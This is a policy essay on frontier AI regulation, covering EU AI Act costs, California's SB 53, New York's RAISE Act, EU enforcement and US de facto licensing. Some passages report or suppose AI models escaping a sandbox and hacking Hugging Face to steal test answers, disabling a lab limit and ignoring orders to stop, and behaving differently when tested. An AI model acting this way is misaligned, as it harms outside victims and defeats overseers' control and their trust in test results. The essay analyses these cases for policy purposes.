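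Their total was €29,277 a year for a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. Checks on accuracy and robustness were the largest share, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. A company without a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how it builds its products, would also have to create one. The study estimated that this would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

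Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to produce much larger numbers in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. That is close to the study's highest price for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year. For a business with a 10% profit margin, it would equal 40% of the €1 million profit.

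In *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Renda, Moritz Laurer and Timothy Yeung objected to this use of their work. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority. It also assumed that a company did none of the required work already. A business that already tests its product for accuracy would not have to pay for that testing again when the law required it.

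Their reply is even more persuasive for frontier developers. The same €400,000 would be 0.4% of the budget for a model that cost €100 million to train, and leading models cost more. The large developers also already do much of the work. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps in the accord. If all six signatories do hire auditors and write standards by January, a law requiring exactly those steps would add little to their costs beyond the expense of proving compliance to an authority.

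These estimates leave out delay, which is probably the cost that matters most to a frontier developer. In 2021, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of staff time and procedures for fairly ordinary software. They did not include the business a company loses if its best model waits three months for an official to review its file. That loss would be small under a rule that only requires reports and potentially very large under one that requires approval before release, so a single figure for "the cost of regulation" doesn't help much in choosing between them.

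Small companies have a better claim to protection, though rules can exempt many of them by applying only to expensive models or large developers. California's SB 1047 would have covered only very expensive models, but the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* in 2024 that it would still "harm our budding AI ecosystem". Universities and start-ups often build on models that large companies release for anyone to download and modify. If a large company were liable for what others did with such a model, or had to keep the ability to shut it down, it might stop releasing such models. Li's argument is a serious objection to that kind of liability, but it has much less force against a duty to test a model or hire an auditor, which a developer can fulfil before release.

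### Rivals abroad and voluntary measures as foreign policy

The administration's most frequent argument concerns China. Trump said on the day of the accord that the competition would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", and that the United States could not stifle AI because "we're leading by a lot". Vice President J.D. Vance had made a similar case to other governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

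If testing slows companies down, however, an American developer that fully honours the accord loses as much time to a Chinese rival as one that obeys a statute with the same content. Voluntary measures protect the American lead only to the extent that companies can drop them when a rival comes close, which is also when the public would most want them kept. The argument is stronger against rules that are slower or clumsier than what companies would do on their own. It also assumes that rivals will not cooperate, and the record on that is mixed. During Xi's visit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

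The United States has promoted the same approach abroad. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke in favour of "the rejection of global governance" at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He still supported some regulation, and said that governments should update existing rules for particular sectors and uses, according to MeriTalk. Under that approach, a medicines or banking regulator would supervise AI products in its own field. It is less clear who would supervise a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's servers during a test, since the incident belongs to no single sector. Voluntary measures would have to cover most of that gap.

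The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which the United States signed together with more than 80 countries. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The new text stresses "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, along with policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The first declaration in the series, which 28 signatories agreed to at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused much more on safety.

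MeriTalk interprets the declaration as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. The tone has changed, and the administration can now cite a widely supported text that endorses its preferred method. But the declaration is not binding, and its reference to "appropriate policy frameworks" leaves room for legislation. The European Union signed it while keeping the AI Act, and China did so while keeping its own binding rules on generative AI, so both evidently saw no conflict between endorsing voluntary measures and passing laws.

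## The case for mandatory disclosure

Legislators who do not know which safeguards work can still require companies to disclose what they are doing. Supporters of disclosure laws think a developer's first legal duties should be to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents to an authority and let employees warn of dangers without losing their jobs.

Disclosure produces evidence that legislators lack. If every frontier developer had to explain how it tests for biological risk and report when its filters failed, officials could compare the methods, learn which filters fail most often, and then write a better rule. Californians call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, co-led the expert group that wrote it. As Singer,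 Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check what they claim about it.

If the law also requires a company to follow its published framework, breaking it can lead to a lawsuit as well as criticism. Publication may help companies that want to be careful, because in the repeated game between two developers, each has reason to keep testing only while it can see that the other is testing too.

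Employees often know about a danger before any outsider does. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted those words in its analysis of SB 1047.

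Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Some developers also support disclosure laws. Anthropic backed SB 53 early, though it would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that tougher rules would give OpenAI a "regulatory moat", an advantage over competitors less able to afford compliance. Large developers' support suggests that they can afford these duties, but it may also mean that the duties change little of what they do.

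### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

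The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

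A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model files and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

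A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report contains basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that includes this information is enough. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

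All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's files, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
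- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or bar them by contract from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other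 punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who works on a shopping assistant and happens to see dangerous biology results probably does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it might not help if the danger broke no law, which is often the case under a disclosure law. SB 53 also leaves journalists off its list of recipients for protected reports.

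The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in that group.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. They replaced a test based on the cost of computation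 with California's $500 million revenue test, and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's amended act closely follows SB 53 in many respects (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two). Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and both define a critical safety incident the same way. But developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Developers must also file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk.

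The most important difference may be who runs the system. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and the office can write new rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power to do so. Another California agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but the legislature must make any change. If incident reports in New York turn out to be too vague, officials may be able to ask for more detail without a new statute.

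Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### An accident under both laws

Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco has a laboratory in New York, where an unreleased model controls equipment for growing bacteria. On Monday 1 February 2027, the model disables a limit set by staff, ignores their instruction to stop, and releases a gas that puts two technicians in hospital. Staff establish the cause the same day. Because the company lost control of a model and people were injured, the accident is a critical safety incident under both California and New York law.

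| Date | What has to happen | Who learns about the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2027 | If there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company alerts an appropriate authority, as California requires | The authority, such as the fire service |
| 4 February 2027 | The company reports the incident to New York | State officials |
| 16 February 2027 | The company reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services | State officials, who may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government |
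| From 1 January 2028 | The office includes the accident in its annual report | Legislators and the public, in anonymised and aggregated form |

The California report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company does not have to explain how the model got past the limit or whether it had done something similar before. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so the state can refuse a journalist's request for it. Unless the company or someone else discloses the incident, the public may wait eleven months for an entry that does not name the company.

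Now suppose a technician cuts the power before any gas escapes. The model behaved the same way, but nobody is injured, so the company must report only if the model used deception and the event shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that neither condition holds. Officials would then not learn about a failure that could injure someone next time.

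### The first year of SB 53

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers, who wanted to measure the models' hacking skills, had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and placed the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

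Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain. They thought the models might have used deception, but that it would be hard to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased when the damage was limited and nobody was physically hurt. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

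The public therefore learned about the attack from its victim and from OpenAI's voluntary statement. But voluntary disclosure has been incomplete. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack on the condition that they not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded.

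The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own framework. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for protections against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that a company that writes its own obligations can also argue about what they mean.

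California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

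The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may come up in the case. But the Attorney General evidently could sue an AI company over its safety practices without an AI disclosure law, though he had to seek the information he needed by subpoena after the attack was public.

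There is little public evidence on how well companies have complied. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of compliance, because Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated one in 2025, before the law took effect. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are confidential, and the state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. A low count in that summary could mean that few things went wrong or that the definition of an incident excluded most of them.

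Many details of the law are also unsettled. The open questions Singer and colleagues list include how much detail a framework should contain and how officials should sort incident reports. California lawmakers introduced further bills in December 2026, on the first day of their new session, that include independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

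Arnold and Llerena propose a simpler change to incident reporting. Developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if it caused no harm, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. They could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the laboratory accident in which nobody was hurt. It would produce more reports, so the agency would need staff who could understand them.

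### Weak plans and weaker promises

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safeguards, so a weak plan can comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach". Supporters reply that publishing a weak plan at least lets customers, investors and legislators compare it with better ones. This only helps if they can recognise a weak plan and are willing to act on it. A bank choosing a customer assistant may care much more about price than about the developer's biosecurity thresholds.

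A related objection is that nobody routinely checks whether a company follows its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The narrow whistleblower protection is therefore a more serious problem, since an employee may be the only person who can tell the Attorney General about a skipped test. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

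The more troubling possibility is that companies will promise less once their promises bind them. Suppose that a promise to delay any dangerous model improves a company's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, and that the company sees a 10% chance that it will break the promise. If the fine is $1 million and the authority always detects a breach, the promise has an expected legal cost of $100,000, so the company still gains by making it. With a fine of $100 million, the expected cost is $10 million. The company would do better to drop the promise or to write it so vaguely that no court could say when it was broken. (These figures are invented, apart from the $1 million maximum.)

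SB 53's low penalty gives companies little reason to weaken their frameworks or to follow them. A higher penalty would make companies more likely to keep their commitments, but it would also give them more reason to commit to less. A legislature can avoid this trade-off only by setting minimum requirements that apply regardless of what companies' frameworks say, and to do that it needs to know which safeguards to require.

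The evidence so far is suggestive. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents lets a company make ambitious promises in one and enforceable promises in the other. Two months later, Anthropic retreated from its unconditional promise to hold models back, but there is no sign that SB 53 caused the retreat.

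Defenders of disclosure can reasonably answer that if a company withdraws a promise as soon as it becomes enforceable, the promise was never worth much. The law also makes the withdrawal easier to notice, because a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework. But an enforceable promise can be worth less to the public than a voluntary one the company would have kept. This is most likely with research goals and untested safeguards, where an honest company can't be sure of succeeding.

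Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that disclosure can work at all for the most capable models. Outsiders can check a simple statistical tool once the company publishes its method. But if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, the developer can publish the full results and still mislead everyone, including itself. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone. It is a good reason not to rely on published test results, but it applies less to incident reports, which record what a model did outside a test, though only after something has gone wrong.

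### Whether publication helps attackers

A detailed account of how a model's filters work could help someone get past them, and an incident report could describe an unfixed software flaw. SB 53 allows developers to remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, the kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years. Incident reports and summaries on internal use go to the state confidentially.

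These rules answer most of the objection, but they also weaken the case for disclosure. The developer decides what to remove, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers and employees of rival companies quickly identified the important questions, such as how secure the sandbox had been and how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. They could do so because OpenAI had published an account of the attack. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with the Office of Emergency Services, they would have had nothing to examine.

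## The case for binding safety duties and approval before release

A disclosure law such as SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a dangerous release. If a developer learns that its new model helps novices plan a biological attack, it can publish the result, admit that its filters are weak and start selling access. Supporters of binding safety duties want an authority that can order better filters, while supporters of approval before release want the model kept off the market until an authority has cleared it.

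Warnings work best when the people at risk read them. A shopper with a nut allergy can read a label and put the packet back. But most victims of a biological attack planned with an AI model's help would never have used the model, so they could not have protected themselves by avoiding it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, gives a fuller version of the argument. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them, and the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once the model is in use. If someone steals the model's files or the company publishes them, the abilities can spread quickly and nobody can recall the copies. The paper therefore calls for safety standards and an authority able to enforce them, and discusses licensing as one way to do this. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*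 adds that competitive pressure on companies to rush makes binding rules more important, because most other government documents on AI safety are broad principles with weak enforcement.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. In the US Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body in 2023. Their 2025 bill, which Congress has not passed, would have barred companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they joined a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

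Industry support has been less steady. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke their licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Advocates of approval often point to medicines. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. Doctors in other countries, where pregnant women had been taking the drug for morning sickness, then linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Americans escaped most of the harm because the FDA had the power to keep the drug off the market.

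Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within a set period. Congress then changed the law to require the agency's approval. The Senate's 2026 draft on AI resembles the older drug law because it would let the government block a model but would not require developers to obtain clearance. If the authority is overworked, that kind of rule lets dangerous products through, while an approval requirement holds back safe ones.

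Part of the comparison with drug regulation holds well. A drug company and an AI developer both know more than their customers about a product that can do irreversible harm, and both earn money by selling it early. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company, since it has the evidence.

The comparison is weaker on testing. A drug is a fixed substance used to treat a particular illness, so a trial can compare patients who receive it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single use, its abilities change when someone connects it to new tools, and much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies further difficulties: the product that needs approval is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and many companies share responsibility for what a model does. Carpenter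 and Ezell think better testing methods could overcome some of these problems.

AI models also change faster than drugs. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary new drug review in about ten months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model. A regulator could limit review to major changes. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA already lets manufacturers obtain clearance in advance for a defined range of updates. That works when the manufacturer can predict what an update will do, which is harder with a new frontier model.

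Bengio, Hinton and colleagues drew on aviation when they proposed that AI developers make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must show that any one system is expected to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can do this because engineers understand how metal fatigues and how often parts break. AI developers do not yet understand their models well enough to do the same.

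Aviation also shows how approval can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Regulators did not fully understand a control system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI authority that relied on a developer's own test results could make the same mistake. But the power to withdraw a product is valuable even when approval has failed. Regulators could still ground the 737 MAX, and the FAA did so for 20 months.

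Neither comparison deals well with harm before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while researchers were testing the models. A rule that governs only when a company may sell a model would not have prevented the attack, and might have kept a dangerous model running inside the company for longer.

### When a review is worth the delay

The main drawback of approval is the delay, and the benefit depends on how well the authority can test. Let *q* be the chance that a model released without review would cause a catastrophe, *H* the harm from that catastrophe, and *d* the chance that a review would find the danger and lead to a fix. A review then prevents an expected harm of *q* × *d* × *H*, and is worthwhile if this exceeds the loss from the delay, *C*.

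Some invented figures show how much depends on *d*. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, a model has a 1% chance of causing it, and a three-month delay for review costs society $2 billion. If the review has a 10% chance of catching the danger, it prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, which is less than the delay costs. With a 50% chance, it prevents an expected $5 billion. But if the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is only 0.1%, the better review prevents an expected $500 million, which again is less than the delay costs.

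This favours approval for the few models that show signs of severe danger, and lighter rules for the rest. It also explains why people who agree about the danger can disagree about licensing. One may trust officials to find a hidden biological risk, while another expects them to find only what the developer already knew. A company may also prepare more carefully if it expects an examination, an important benefit that the calculation leaves out. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a delay can do to safety. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them, so holding it back could help attackers who have found the same flaws with another model.

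### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced models but does not require them to get approval before release. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model (a company that offers one under its own name) must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

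Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add models below that line. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include biological weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

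The Act does not specify which filter a developer must use or how well it must work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a signatory must define levels of risk for a danger such as biological weapons, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and release the model only if it falls within them. It must normally report its assessment to the Commission before the model reaches the market. The company still chooses its own criteria, as under a voluntary framework, but it must justify them to a regulator with legal powers.

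The code also gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. California allows fifteen days for almost every reportable incident.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has said that companies that don't sign the code can expect more requests for information. Christoph thinks this difference in treatment could encourage others to sign if the Commission applies it visibly.

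The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. If it suspected that a model's biological safeguards were too weak, it could act in stages:

1. It can demand documents, such as the developer's test results. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine for that alone, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes.
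2. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A panel of 60 scientists can also prompt an evaluation by warning of a systemic risk.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In a serious case, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
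4. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before taking stronger enforcement steps, Commission officials may negotiate with the company. If the company offers a remedy, such as a stronger filter, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This is one way to create an enforceable duty that draws on the company's knowledge of its own model, without requiring legislators to choose the filter.

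A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine. Under it, companies can see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These rights slow the process, but they make it harder for officials to punish a company without showing their evidence.

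### The first European cases

Before August, the Commission relied largely on companies' cooperation. In the spring, OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while officials in Brussels remained frustrated over Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that officials would obtain access to Mythos, "if needed", once the enforcement powers began. Even so, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when talks are not enough.

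The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies worldwide received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A request can precede an investigation but does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach.

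The AI Office faced a more difficult case after the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The power to make such requests is a practical advantage over the voluntary system, under which OpenAI had been able to decide what outside researchers could examine.

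In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

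A legal dispute over the Act's scope could stop the case. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover an attack during an internal test, however much damage the attack did. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risk. The Act's preamble partly supports that view, because it calls for providers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life.

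Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out four ways to read the Act as covering models that companies use internally, along with objections based on the research exemptions. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether that limit applies to a model that reached the real world by escaping. If the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, Europe's most powerful AI regulator has no authority under the Act over some of the most worrying things frontier models have done so far.

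In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They noted that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

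### Licensing without a licensing law in the United States

The United States has no law requiring approval for AI models, but in June 2026 its government took two of the most advanced ones off the market. The episode began with President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to companies' top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement.

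Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, but American law can also treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. Separately, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

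Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The description is partly fair, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's models will treat a request to delay its own almost as an order, even if it may legally refuse. But the arrangement lacks the usual features of a licence, such as a public application process and stated grounds for refusal.

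The government's case rests on security, which the June order's title pairs with innovation. If officials see a model before release, they can test it for serious hacking abilities and help protect vulnerable systems before attackers can use it. A negotiated arrangement is also faster than legislation. Officials could act ten days after the order, when Congress had not agreed on a frontier AI law. They also have a reason to keep some details secret, because a published list of tests could help companies train models to pass them or show adversaries which dangers the government cannot detect.

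The 28 organisations that signed the September letter published by ARI agreed that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and procedures. They also objected that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law on the same subject. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, to the consumer group Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for more.

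In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. A government could delay a model because it is dangerous, because the company has criticised the president, or because a competitor has better connections, and the public would see the same delay in each case. There is no public evidence that politics decided the June cases, but secrecy makes that suspicion hard to disprove.

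The American and European approaches have nearly opposite weaknesses. American officials removed two models within days, under standards that outsiders could not examine. European officials work under published rules and must hear the company's side, but four months after gaining their powers they had not announced a formal investigation.

### China and South Korea

China has come closest to general approval before public launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can examine the submitted material and test the service themselves. Hundreds of services have completed the process, and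 the regulator publishes lists of them.

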